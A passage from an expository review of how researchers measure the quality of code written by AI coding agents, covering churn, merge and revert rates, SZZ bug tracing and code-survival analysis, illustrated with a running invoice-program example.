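Rahman and colleagues found it even harder to predict when a file would change. For the files that did change, they tried to predict whether the first modification would come within a day, a week, a month or later. The best models scored 0.31 on a measure that weights the four periods equally, against 0.25 for guessing. A file's recent changes were again the most useful predictor, and the record of the pull request's author was less useful.

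All these tests measured whether files were later modified, not whether they had defects. If Ben adds a discount field to a file that the agent once edited, the file counts as modified, even if he never touches the agent's lines. About 80% of the files changed in some way. It is not surprising that files that changed often recently keep changing, and this is a much weaker finding than the link between churn and defects in Windows. A maintainer could use the result to guess which files will need attention again, but not to decide which agent writes sounder code.

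The words in code may still be useful for finding defects. Pham and Nguyen (2024) found in *Defect Prediction with Content-based Features* that words predicted defects better than size and complexity did in human-written Java projects. They did not compare words with recent changes, the predictor that worked so well for Rahman and colleagues. To learn whether the Windows finding carries over to agents, researchers would need to test whether recent changes predict defects in agent-written code.

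### Churn within two weeks

In the debate about AI and code quality, "churn" often has a narrower meaning, which comes from GitClear, a company that sells tools for measuring developers' work. *Coding on Copilot* (GitClear, 2024) defines churn as the percentage of lines that are reverted or updated less than two weeks after they were written. This is a better sign of rework than Nagappan and Ball's M1, which counts every added or changed line, including the first version of a new feature.

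GitClear analysed 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and projected that churn in 2024 would be double its level in 2021, before AI assistants were common. But the analysis compares years rather than AI-written and human-written lines, and much else about software work changed between 2021 and 2024. The data also ends before Devin's release, so it covers completion tools rather than agents.

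GitClear can now measure AI use more directly by connecting to Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Its *Atlas of Developer Analytics* summarises a January 2026 study in which heavy AI users produced nine times as much churn as non-users, but four to ten times as much durable code. These are raw amounts, so they have the same weakness as the raw counts in Windows. Per unit of durable code, heavy users' churn could be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.25 times that of non-users. GitClear also notes that the higher output partly reflects which developers use AI most.

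GitClear's more recent findings on churn are milder. LeadDev, a site for engineering managers, reports that GitClear and the software company GitKraken studied 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. Bill Harding, GitClear's chief executive, told the site that churn had increased "only somewhat".

Rahman and colleagues investigated whether agents' code is "disposable", as GitClear's early findings might suggest. They separated Devin, which teams assign tasks to much as they would to a colleague, from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. They call these four supervised assistants because a developer starts each task and reviews the result. The table shows the share of lines that someone changed or deleted within 14 days of the merge, with every pull request weighted equally.

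| Author of the merged code | Lines modified within 14 days |
|---|---|
| Supervised assistants | 8.3% |
| Devin | 12.0% |
| Humans | 9.6% |

These shares combine busy and quiet repositories. When Rahman and colleagues compared code within the same repository and adjusted for pull request size, lines written by agents changed at 1.01 times the rate for human-written lines in the first two weeks (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.23). For supervised assistants alone, the figure was 1.10 (0.84 to 1.44), although their overall share was lower than the human one. These results are therefore not good evidence that people rework agents' code earlier or later than human code.

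This does not refute GitClear's trend. Churn could rise in all code if people also use AI to write code they commit under their own names. GitClear also measures churn from when someone writes a line, whereas Rahman and colleagues measure it from the merge, so they leave out corrections made during review.

Two weeks is also a short time in which to find a defect. Ana fixed the agent's time-zone fault four weeks after the merge, so her fix would not have counted as churn on either clock, though a spelling correction made the morning after the merge would have.

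## What do merge rates and revert rates show?

Churn counts edits regardless of the reason for them. Merges and reverts reflect people's judgment of the code more directly, because someone has to decide whether to accept or remove a whole change. Maintainers merge a pull request before anyone depends on its code, and may later revert it after some experience of using it.

### How often do projects merge agents' work?

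Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, compared pull requests that the same developers made with and without an agent. They searched GitHub for pull requests opened between February and April 2025 that contained the note "Generated with Claude Code", and kept 567 from 157 projects. They then selected an equal number of human-written pull requests by the same developers in the same projects, going back to April 2024 when necessary.

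Projects merged 475 of the 567 Claude Code pull requests (83.8%) and 516 of the 567 human ones (91.0%), counting only requests that had been merged or closed. The difference is statistically significant, but the merged requests were similar in how long they took and how often they had later commits. The median time to merge was a little over an hour in both groups, and 54.9% of the merged Claude Code requests had no commits after the first, compared with 58.5% of the human ones.

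The 92 rejected requests are weak evidence about the quality of the code. Projects closed 59 of them without explanation. In 11 cases the team had chosen another solution, and in five the developer had opened the request only to run the automatic checks. Projects cited a technical fault in only four, one of which broke the user interface.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, looked into this on a larger scale. They took agents' pull requests from AIDev projects with at least 500 stars, kept the 9,799 on which a person had commented, and inspected 717 by hand. Of the 353 rejected requests in this sample:

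- 126 (35.7%) showed a fault in the agent's work, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work.
- 110 (31.2%) failed for reasons of workflow. For example, they duplicated other work, went to the wrong place or sat inactive until someone closed them.
- 117 (33.1%) contained no evidence of the reason.

This can change how two agents compare. Among the 9,799 requests, projects merged 71% of Codex's and 54% of Devin's. In the sample, visible faults explained 48% of Codex's rejections but only 24% of Devin's. Multiplying these shares by each agent's overall rejection rate suggests that projects rejected about 14% of Codex's requests and 11% of Devin's for a visible fault. Codex's 17-point lead disappears on this measure, but neither agent is clearly ahead because a third of the rejections are unexplained.

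A merge rate also doesn't show how much reviewers helped. Of the 364 merged requests that Peralta and colleagues inspected, 28 were merged after the agent revised them in response to feedback, and another 28 after a reviewer added commits. All 56 count as successes in a merge rate. Copilot and Devin account for 54 of them and Codex for one. Codex may need less help, or its users may help it before they open the request.

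Microsoft's .NET team has published a detailed account of using Copilot's agent in `dotnet/runtime`, the large repository that holds the core of the company's .NET software platform. The agent opened 878 pull requests there between May 2025 and March 2026, each at a maintainer's request. According to Microsoft, the project merged 67.9% of the agent's pull requests that it had decided on, compared with 87.1% of those from Microsoft employees and 79.7% of those from outside contributors. The agent's rate counts 56 closed pull requests in which it had changed no lines, sometimes because the developer had dropped the task or the problem no longer existed. Without these, its rate would be 73.1%.

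One of the closed requests was arguably a success. An engineer had asked Copilot to make the platform reject a kind of search pattern it had always accepted. The agent did so correctly but had to change existing tests, and from these the engineer learned that the old behavior was deliberate. The engineer closed both the request and the issue, and estimated that finding this out by hand would have taken several hours.

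### Fewer people check the code

The meaning of a merge depends on who reviews the change. METR's maintainers, for example, rejected patches that their own projects had once merged. The person who requested an agent's work may be the only one who checks it. Raida and Hou sorted 25,264 agent pull requests by who reviewed them and who committed to them. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that one developer usually did both the reviewing and the fixing. In that case, a merge shows only that the person who wanted the change was satisfied with it.

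Review is also getting thinner in organizations with more people to do it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public repositories of 224 organizations that develop AI. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI received a formal review from someone other than the author, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for requests with such traces. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level on AI-assisted requests and to 46% on the others. Part of that fall may come from longer code rather than less careful reading.

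*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The developers reached the target in the tenth month, by which time the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

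The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share of requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automatic reviews rose from about 19% of requests to 84%. People were examining much less of the code, but the merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, which on its own would suggest that the company had become slightly stricter. He and colleagues therefore put more weight on what happened after the merge.

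### How researchers find reverts

Developers can undo a change in several ways, and each search method finds only some of them. The simplest is to search commit messages for Git's standard revert wording. Another is to look for the branch names that GitHub creates when someone presses the "Revert" button on a merged pull request. These names begin with `revert-` and the number of the original pull request, so they identify what the developer undid.

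A third method compares the diffs instead of the wording. A complete revert removes every line the original change added and restores every line it removed. When Ben shortened the payment term in the invoice program, his diff removed `days = 30` and added `days = 14`. A later commit that removes `days = 14` and adds `days = 30` undoes Ben's change, even if its message is only "Customers complained". The table shows what each method would find if Ana wanted to undo the agent's 60-line feature on the day of the merge.

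| What Ana does | Message search | Branch-name search | Reversed-diff search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs `git revert` and keeps the standard message | Found | Missed | Found |
| Presses GitHub's "Revert" button | Found | Found | Found |
| Deletes all 60 lines by hand | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Deletes 40 of the lines | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Repairs the faulty line | Missed | Missed | Missed |

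A month later, even the third row would be uncertain. Ben would have edited one of the 60 lines by then, so deleting the feature would no longer exactly reverse the agent's commit. A search that accepted near matches would also pick up ordinary edits.

*An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection* (2026) describes a partial revert in the open-source project zuul. A developer reverted an earlier commit with the standard kind of message, found that this affected too many other parts of the program, and then undid some of the revert. The second message begins "Reverted the part of the previous commit" and explains why, but it doesn't give the commit's identifier. A search for the word "revert" would find this second commit, along with every other commit that mentions the word, but a search for a reversed diff would miss it. It would also be wrong to count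 the first revert as a final rejection, because the developer then restored part of what it had removed.

Some discarded work leaves no record in the project. jpaul.me's *Your AI Just Force-Pushed Over a Day of Work. Now What?* (2026) recommends `git revert` because it never rewrites history, but Git also lets developers drop a bad commit, which is safest before they have shared it. An agent whose users habitually do this will have a low revert rate.

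Revert rates also depend on how long a study tracks each patch. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) studied Linux kernel patches from long before coding agents, and identified reverts by searching for commit messages that contained "revert" and a commit identifier. Developers had reverted 2.81% of the patches that people wrote entirely by hand, but only about 0.3% of those prompted by bug-detection tools or written by automatic patch generators. The median time to revert was 20 days for generated patches and 250 days for patches prompted by bug-detection tools, so a study that tracked each patch for a month would have missed most reverts in the second group.

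The largest gap is the last row of the table. Reverting makes sense when someone notices a fault quickly and can't easily repair it. Ana fixed the wrong dates by changing one line, so the agent's pull request counts as merged and never reverted, the best possible result on both measures.

### Reverts inside pull requests

Studies of coding agents and reverts count different things. *When AI Code Doesn't Stick* (Oukay, Begoug and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,580 pull requests by the five agents in the AIDev dataset. It found at least one reverting commit in 2.66% of them, with rates ranging from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for Copilot. The paper describes the reverted changes as ones that people judged unsuitable "after integration", and it treats the range as a sign that the agents differ in reliability.

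However, the commits in a pull request are normally made before the merge. If Ben objects to part of the agent's draft and the agent removes it with `git revert`, the request counts toward the 2.66% even though the unwanted code never reached the main branch. A request made only to undo someone else's older change also counts. But if Ana merges a request and reverts it a week later, her revert doesn't add the original request to the count, because the revert commit is outside that request. The 2.66% is therefore better understood as a measure of visible changes of mind during the work than as a revert rate for merged code.

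This also suggests that the gap between Codex and Copilot may have more to do with where the drafting happens than with which agent writes better code. In the sample that Peralta and colleagues inspected, reviewers took a visible part in 59% of Copilot's merged pull requests and in under 1% of Codex's. Copilot often revises its work in public, where each reversal leaves a commit, while Codex's users can discard a bad attempt before they open a pull request.

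Oukay and colleagues read 500 commits that reverted agents' changes and attributed about as many to side effects and overengineering (22.3%) as to code that did not work correctly (22.1%). They attributed another 17.7% to code quality and 12.5% to problems with dependencies, the outside packages that a program relies on.

He and colleagues used a different measure, the share of all pull requests that are reverts. It declined slightly as the company adopted AI. Revert requests per developer grew to 1.4 times their earlier number, but all requests grew to 1.8 times theirs, so the share fell even though people were undoing more changes than before. Reverts also come some time after the work they undo, which keeps the share down while output is growing fast.

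He and colleagues' data does not link each revert to the request it undid, so it can't show whether the company reverted AI-authored work more often than other work. But AI was writing most of the code by the end, so a sharp rise in faulty merges should have produced more reverts relative to output. They see the revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems about right.

### How often do developers undo merged work?

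Three sources come closer to a true revert rate, which is the share of accepted changes that are later undone.

The census by Khosravani and Mockus, whose search for traces of agents the first section described, is the widest in scope. It uses World of Code, a research index of Git repositories, at three dates: December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026. Khosravani and Mockus removed copied repositories to avoid counting commits twice, merged the different names each person commits under, and kept agents' accounts separate from people's. They then checked 495 of their detections by hand. Detections based on bot accounts were all correct, while those based on signatures in commit messages were correct 75% of the time in the October 2025 data and 90.5% in the April 2026 data. They compared the quality of each agent's commits with that of human commits in the same projects. They report revert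 rates for Claude Code, OpenHands and Aider, an open-source tool that developers run in a terminal.

Microsoft's .NET team identified reverts by searching for merged pull requests with "revert" in the title that referred to another pull request. Gupta (2026), in *Rise of the Overnight Agents*, identified them by the branch names that GitHub's revert button creates. Gupta is a co-founder of Greptile, which sells automatic code review. The data covers pull requests that Greptile reviewed between mid-March and mid-April 2026.

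| Source | Agent | Denominator | Agent's work reverted | Comparison work reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khosravani and Mockus | Claude Code | Commits | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Aider | Commits | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | OpenHands | Commits | 1.38% | 1.03% |
| Microsoft | Copilot | Merged pull requests | 0.56% (3 of 535) | 0.78% (33 of 4,251) |
| Gupta | Codex | 25,948 merged pull requests | 0.12% | 0.27% of 674,880 |
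| Gupta | Claude Code | 198,969 merged pull requests | 0.18% | 0.27% of 674,880 |
| Gupta | Cursor | 7,335 merged pull requests | 0.34% | 0.27% of 674,880 |
| Gupta | Devin | 11,131 merged pull requests | 0.35% | 0.27% of 674,880 |

The revert rates in the comparison column range from 0.27% to 1.6%, a sixfold difference, although nearly all of this work is nominally human. Differences between projects and in how each source found its reverts could easily explain that range, so comparing rates from different rows can mislead. An agent with a 1% revert rate would be below the highest of these baselines but at almost four times the lowest.

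In each source, some agents do better than the baseline and some do worse. Claude Code does better than the human work in both sources that cover it, which is somewhat reassuring because the two used different units and different data. Khosravani and Mockus suggest that OpenHands does worse because people often use it in new projects, where experiments are common. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which followed merged pull requests for 90 days, also found that the agents differed more from one another than from humans on several measures of quality and maintenance.

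None of the comparison groups is purely human. Microsoft's 4,251 requests include 666 from other bots, such as those that update dependencies. Gupta suspects that much of the "human" code in the Greptile data is AI-written, because many developers now use AI in their editors. Developers may also give agents the easier tasks. Gupta looked for signs of this by comparing requests of similar size from the same developers. Among requests that changed one file, AI-authored ones were reverted slightly more often than human ones (3.36 against 2.99 per thousand). Among those that changed more than ten files, AI-authored ones were reverted less often (2.57 against 3.57). Gupta acknowledges that size is only a rough guide to difficulty.

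### How many changes does a comparison need?

Reverts are rare, so even a large study may contain only a handful. Microsoft counted three among 535 Copilot requests. If the .NET team had reverted Copilot's requests at the same rate as the others, it would have reverted about four. The 95% confidence interval for Copilot's underlying revert rate runs from about 0.1% to 1.6%, so the rate could be a fraction of the comparison rate or twice as high. Microsoft says the difference between the two rates is not statistically meaningful.

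Suppose that the true rates are the census's 1.1% for Claude Code and 1.6% for humans. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is none. The standard formula for the number of commits needed in each group is:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.011 × 0.989 + 0.016 × 0.984) / (0.016 − 0.011)²
  ≈ 8,300
```

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle part measures how much the two counts vary by chance. The denominator is the squared difference between the rates, so halving the difference requires roughly four times as many commits. With 8,300 commits in each group, the researcher would expect about 91 reverts of Claude Code's work and 133 of the human work.

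The formula assumes that commits are independent, but commits from one project share reviewers, tests and habits, and a developer who abandons a feature may revert ten commits in an afternoon. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of commits per project and ρ (rho) measures how alike commits from the same project are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical outcomes. The census's October 2025 data has about 49 Claude Code commits per project. At that number, each group would need about 16,000 commits if ρ were only 0.02, and about 28,000 if it were 0.05. Comparing agent and human commits within the same projects, as the census does, can reduce these numbers, because a project with a high revert rate for one group tends to have a high rate for the other.

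The census found far more Claude Code commits than this. But Khosravani and Mockus don't say how many commits the revert rates are based on or how they identified reverts, so it is hard to judge the margin of error or what reverts they may have missed.

In Gupta's data, Claude Code had 358 reverts, compared with about 541 expected at the human rate. Codex had 31, compared with 71 expected. Chance is unlikely to explain either gap, even allowing for a good deal of clustering. Cursor had 25 reverts compared with 20 expected, and Devin had 39 compared with 30, but chance could explain both of these differences.

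The .NET team would need more than 20,000 merged pull requests in each group to confirm a difference as small as the one it observed. Copilot had 1,885 across all seven repositories that Microsoft examined. A project the size of Ana and Ben's could use an agent for years without learning anything from the agent's revert rate.

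## Can bugs be traced back to the commits that caused them?

Revert rates miss any fault that someone repairs by editing a few lines, as Ana did with the invoice dates. Bug tracing starts from these repairs and works back to the commits that probably introduced the faults. The usual method is SZZ, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. Researchers can use it to count how many bug-introducing commits came from agents and how many from people.

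### SZZ on five lines of code

Here is a shortened version of the function in Ana and Ben's program, just before Ana's repair. The left column shows who last changed each line, according to `git blame`.

```
agent | def due_date():
Ben   |     days = 14
agent |     today = server_date()
agent |     due = today + timedelta(days=days)
agent |     return due
```

SZZ takes four steps:

1. Find a commit that fixes a bug. Ana's message, "Fix due date near midnight", contains the word "fix".
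2. Take the lines that this commit deletes or changes. Ana replaced `today = server_date()` with `today = office_date()`, so only the third line counts.
3. Run `git blame` on that line in the version just before the fix.
4. Name the commit that last touched it, which is the agent's squashed commit from four weeks earlier.

In this case SZZ gets the right answer. Herbold and colleagues explain that the original version had more safeguards. It looked for a bug report's number in the message of the fixing commit, then checked the link in other ways, such as whether the report was assigned to that commit's author. It also treated a commit as a suspect cause if it came after the bug report, because the bug already existed by then. Some later studies only search commit messages for keywords.

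### Where the tracing goes wrong

Git blame finds the last commit that changed a line, which may not be the one that introduced the bug. *AgenticSZZ* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the two differ, using 2,102 bug fixes from the Linux kernel and other C and Java projects. The developers had themselves identified the commits that caused the bugs. The table shows where those commits were, with invented examples of how each case could arise in the invoice program.

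| Where the guilty commit was | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Among the commits that blame names | 57.2% | Ana changes the line in which the agent used the server's date |
| Earlier than the commits that blame names | 10.3% | Ben has since reformatted the agent's faulty line, so blame names Ben |
| Later than the commits that blame names | 17.7% | The agent's line was correct until Ben changed a setting that moved the program to a server abroad |
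| Out of reach, because the fix only adds lines | 14.1% | Ana adds a check for a payment term of zero days and deletes nothing |
| On a parallel branch | 0.7% | The bug came in on one branch, and blame follows the other |

Formatting changes could distort a comparison between agents and people. If an agent tidies old code, SZZ will attribute people's bugs to the agent, and if a person reformats an agent's code, SZZ will attribute the agent's bugs to that person. Several versions of SZZ try to avoid this by ignoring changes to comments and spacing, or by recognising refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does. Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, compared three such versions with the original on four sets of fixes, and none scored higher than the original on any set.

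When a fix only adds lines, researchers can check which commits last changed the neighbouring lines. Shi and colleagues found that this identified the commit that caused the bug in 54% of such cases. The method doesn't help when the cause is in a different file from the fix. *AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that this happens with 7.2% of fixes in the Linux kernel. In one of the paper's examples, developers changed a storage driver to fix a bug caused by a commit that had rewritten a shared library four years earlier.

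When a bug fix includes other changes, SZZ can flag commits that didn't cause the bug. If Ana had also lengthened the payment term in the same commit, SZZ would have traced that line too and wrongly identified Ben's change as the source of a bug. Shi and colleagues found that in 36.6% of the cases where blame identified the commit that introduced the bug, it also identified at least one other commit.

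The first step, finding the bug fixes, is also error-prone. A keyword search would treat "Fix typo in invoice footer" as a bug fix. Herbold and colleagues found that only half of the commits SZZ identifies as bug fixes are correct, and that it misses about a fifth of the real ones. Mislabelled bug reports are part of the problem. For every 100 reports that developers had correctly labelled as bugs, they had wrongly labelled another 74 as bugs.

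### How accurate is SZZ?

Researchers score SZZ on bug fixes for which they already know the commits that caused the bug. Precision is the share of commits SZZ flags that did cause the bug, and recall is the share of bug-causing commits that it flags. The F1 score combines the two and is 1 for a perfect method. On the Linux kernel, Risse and Böhme measured a precision of 0.49 and a recall of 0.60 for the original SZZ, which gives an F1 of 0.54.

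Newer versions replace the fixed steps with an agent. Risse and Böhme collect every commit that changed the same files as the fix, give the agent the fix's message and diff, and ask it to find the commit that caused the bug. There may be more than a thousand candidates. The agent searches them for short strings, such as function names (median length 21 characters), rather than reading them all. The search can work even when a fix only adds lines. One kernel fix added a missing safety check to a function, and the agent found the source of the bug by searching for the commit that had introduced the function.

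Lyu and colleagues give their agent, AGENTSZZ, five tools for searching a project's history. They prompt it to check whether the bug would exist without a given commit. The table compares the F1 scores of both agents with those of the original SZZ.

| Source of the fixes | Original SZZ, by Risse and Böhme | Risse and Böhme's simpler agent | Original SZZ, by Lyu and colleagues | AGENTSZZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
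| Linux kernel | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| C projects on GitHub | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Java projects on GitHub | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Apache projects | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The two agents' scores are not directly comparable because Risse and Böhme score each fix and then average, while Lyu and colleagues pool all the flagged commits. One large fix that leads SZZ to flag a dozen commits can lower a pooled score much more than an averaged one. But both teams found that an agent did far better than the original method on the same fixes.

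A language model might have seen some of the answers in its training data, so Risse and Böhme also tested 100 kernel fixes published after the training cutoff. Their agent identified the right commit in 87 cases. In four of the 13 failures, the commit that caused the bug had not changed any file in the fix, and in three the developers' own answer looked doubtful. The cheapest model they tried cost four cents per fix and still scored 0.79.

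These scores apply only when the starting commit is a bug fix. If half of the supposed fixes are not fixes, and half of the commits blamed by tracing back from genuine fixes are the wrong ones, only about a quarter of all blamed commits are correct. This estimate is rough because the two error rates come from different projects, but it shows how much accuracy a study can lose by identifying fixes carelessly.

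Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran into these errors when they used SZZ to build the benchmark in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* They tested it on 376 fixes for which maintainers had named the pull request that caused the bug. SZZ picked the right pull request for 172 fixes and the wrong one for 90, and gave no answer for 114. They then had two language models review each answer. The models rejected 77 of the 90 wrong answers and 18 of the 172 right ones, so the share of answers that were wrong fell from 34.4% to 7.8%.

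### Does SZZ blame agents more often?

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* used the older kind of SZZ to compare agents with people. It covers the five AIDev agents and popular Python projects, with pull requests up to November 2025. The researchers divided each project's period of agent use into four equal parts. From each part they sampled equal numbers of merged agent and human pull requests, 2,275 of each in total. They searched commit messages for words such as "bug", "crash", "fix" and "resolve", traced the matching commits with SZZ, and counted the pull requests that contained at least one blamed commit.

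The share was slightly lower for agents in all four quarters, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last (p = 0.021). Even then, the effect size was negligible, at 0.068 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

The study cites an earlier test of its SZZ tool that found a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67. Errors this frequent can make a real difference look smaller. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 agent pull requests and 150 of 1,000 human ones really introduced a bug. With that recall, SZZ would catch about 67 of the agent pull requests and 100 of the human ones. With that precision, it would also wrongly flag about 261 others. If these false positives were split evenly between the two groups, SZZ would flag about 198 agent pull requests and 231 human ones in total. Agents would then appear to have introduced only 14% fewer bugs than humans, when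 they had really introduced a third fewer.

Errors that affect agent and human code unequally could instead create a difference, for example if people often reformat agents' code. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that merged agent code in these projects was not much buggier than human code, but weak evidence that it was any better. As in the revert studies, some of the "human" code may be unmarked AI-written code.

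*We blamed 112,000 commits to find out If AI-written code is buggier*, an analysis posted on Hacker News by the user swatiahuja, is more favourable to agents. It applied SZZ to 28 public repositories, compared commits within each repository and adjusted for commit size. Agents steered by a developer had 0.57 times the human odds of introducing a bug (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.76), and nearly autonomous agents had 0.75 times the human odds (0.43 to 0.95). It is unclear who carried out the analysis, so these figures deserve little weight.

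The post identifies a bias that could affect other studies. Some versions of SZZ never count a bug-fixing commit as the source of another bug. If bug fixes make up a larger share of agents' commits than of people's, this rule hides a larger share of agents' mistakes. The post describes a stricter version of SZZ as a check, and says that a result that disappears under it isn't real.

A cruder measure skips blame and checks whether an agent made the commit just before a fix. In the invoice program, if nobody had committed anything else that week, the commit before Ana's fix would have been Ben's change to the payment term, so this measure would attribute the bug to Ben instead of the agent. The measure also depends on how often agents commit. If an agent makes 80% of a project's commits, about 80% of fixes will follow one of them by chance, even if the agent never introduces a bug. Dividing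 by the agent's share of all commits corrects for this, but it still doesn't connect a fix to the fault it repaired.

### Bugs per commit or per line?

Even if SZZ made no mistakes, the result would depend on what the researcher divides by. Suppose that a year of work on the invoice program produces these totals:

| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 200 | 800 |
| Lines added | 20,000 | 40,000 |
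| Commits that SZZ blames | 10 | 36 |
| Blamed commits as a share of all commits | 5% | 4.5% |
| Blamed commits per 1,000 lines added | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Agents look slightly worse than humans per commit but much better per line, because their average commit adds 100 lines and the average human commit adds 50. SZZ traced bugs to ten agent commits. That number would have been nine at the human rate per commit and 18 at the human rate per line.

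Ana should use the rate per commit to estimate how likely the next commit is to need a repair, and the rate per line to estimate how many faults to expect in a given amount of code. But the rate per line makes wordy code look better. If the agent uses 100 lines for a feature that Ben would write in 50, and both versions are equally likely to contain a bug, the agent's rate per line will be half of Ben's, although users get just as many bugs.

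Ana could avoid some of this by comparing commits of similar size, or by counting bugs per completed feature if the project's records allow it. In the five-agent study, the choice matters less than usual for the overall result, because agent and human pull requests changed similar numbers of lines. It would matter more in a ranking of the agents, because the study found that Claude Code and Devin changed more lines than the people they were compared with, and Copilot changed fewer.

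### Bugs that nobody has found yet

SZZ can find a bug only after someone has noticed and fixed it, so recent code looks less buggy than it is. A study that ended three weeks after the merge would have counted the agent's commit as bug-free, because Ana had not yet fixed the wrong dates.

Patel and colleagues describe a case from pytest, the testing tool. A contributor changed how pytest recognises virtual environments, which keep one project's installed packages separate from another's. The change passed its tests and a review. But pytest now looked for a marker that environments made with the popular tool conda lacked, so it mistook test files in installed packages for the user's own. The bug came to light 23 days after the merge and was fixed two days later.

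Many bugs take longer to surface. The benchmark contains 212 pairs of pull requests in which the second fixes a bug that the first introduced. The median gap was 88 days, the mean was 158 and the longest was 1,215, more than three years. The typical delay may be longer than these figures, because the benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody has found. The fix can be quick once someone reports the bug, and in the web framework Django the median time from report to fix was 5.3 days. In 129 of the 212 pairs, the bug produced a wrong result without an error message, much like the wrong invoice dates.

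Agents are new, so their code is usually younger than the human code in the same project, and developers have had less time to find its bugs. Suppose that agents and people each introduce a bug in 10 of every 100 commits, and that developers find and fix half of all bugs within 88 days. If the agent commits are 88 days old and the human ones are several years old, even a perfect version of SZZ would find five bugs per 100 agent commits and nearly ten per 100 human commits, so the agents would seem nearly twice as reliable. A fair comparison uses commits from the same weeks and counts only fixes within a set period after each commit, such as 90 days, though it still misses bugs that take longer to appear.

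The five-agent study avoids most of this problem when it compares agents with people, because it sampled both groups from the same quarters. Its comparison over time is less reliable. The share of agent pull requests with a blamed commit fell significantly between the second and third quarters, and the researchers suggest that reviewers had gained experience or the agents had improved. But there had also been less time to find bugs in the later pull requests, so the share could have fallen even if the code was no better.

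### Could agents have avoided these bugs?

In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel and colleagues gave 11 models the task behind the first pull request in each pair, without mentioning the later defect. They then ran two sets of tests, one for the original task and one from the later fix. Despite its title, the paper does not trace bugs in code that agents had merged.

On average, the models passed the tests for the original task in 60.7% of cases, but passed both those tests and the tests for the later defect in only 14.8%. About three-quarters of the solutions that completed the original task failed at least one test for the later defect. In one case, a program read the output of a Python generator twice, although a generator's output can be read only once. The project's developers had fixed this with one line, but all 11 models failed.

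These results don't show that agents are worse than people. Every pair begins with a change that contained the defect, so the original contributors would have scored zero. The benchmark also tests for one known defect per task and would miss any new ones a model introduced.

The models were usually able to repair the defects. When Patel and colleagues described the defect to five of the models, the models fixed it in 91.2% of cases on average. Asking a model to review its own work helped less. A review raised the best score, Claude Opus 5's, from 24.5% to 35.9%. But it also broke some working solutions, and the share of original tasks the model completed fell from 77.8% to 68.4%.

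## How is the lifetime of code measured?

Bug tracing starts from a fix and works backward, so it misses code that nobody has repaired. Survival analysis starts from the merge and follows every line forward, whether or not anyone touches it again. Medical researchers use the same methods to study how long patients live, which explains the vocabulary. Rahman and colleagues apply three of its terms to code:

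- **Birth:** a line is born when the project merges the pull request that added it.
- **Event:** a line's life ends with the first later commit on the main branch that changes or deletes it.
- **Censoring:** a line is censored if observation ends before its event. The researcher knows only that it lasted at least that long.

In the invoice program, the line Ben edited lasted three weeks and the one Ana repaired lasted four. The lifetimes of the other 58 lines are censored on the day the study ends.

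Under this definition, even a change of indentation ends a line's life. A follow-up paper by the same researchers, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), also tries a stricter definition, which ignores edits that change only names, values or formatting. This excludes many tidying edits, but it would also exclude Ana's repair of the invoice dates, because she only replaced one function name with another.

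### Following a line through later commits

To date an event, a researcher has to recognise the same line in later versions of the project. Git doesn't give lines permanent identifiers, so the researcher has to infer which lines match.

The simplest method tracks code by file name and line number. A researcher records that the agent's code is on line 2 of a file and checks line 2 again later. If a developer adds a one-line comment at the top of the file, the agent's code moves to line 3, so the researcher finds something else on line 2 and records a modification that never happened. If a developer renames the file, every line in it seems to have disappeared.

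Other methods track the identity of each line. With its `--reverse` option, `git blame` starts from an old version and shows the last commit in which each line still existed, so the next commit probably changed or deleted it. Further options follow lines that move within a file or between files. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) get a similar result by replaying the later diffs in order and adjusting a line's number whenever the code above it grows or shrinks. They then check the result with `git blame`.

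Rahman and colleagues tested three trackers against 299 lines whose later history one of them had read by hand.

| Tracker | Recorded modifications that were real | Real modifications that it found |
|---|---|---|
| Line number | 35.9% | 84.0% |
| Reverse blame, without following moves and renames | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Reverse blame, following moves and renames | 98.7% | 92.8% |

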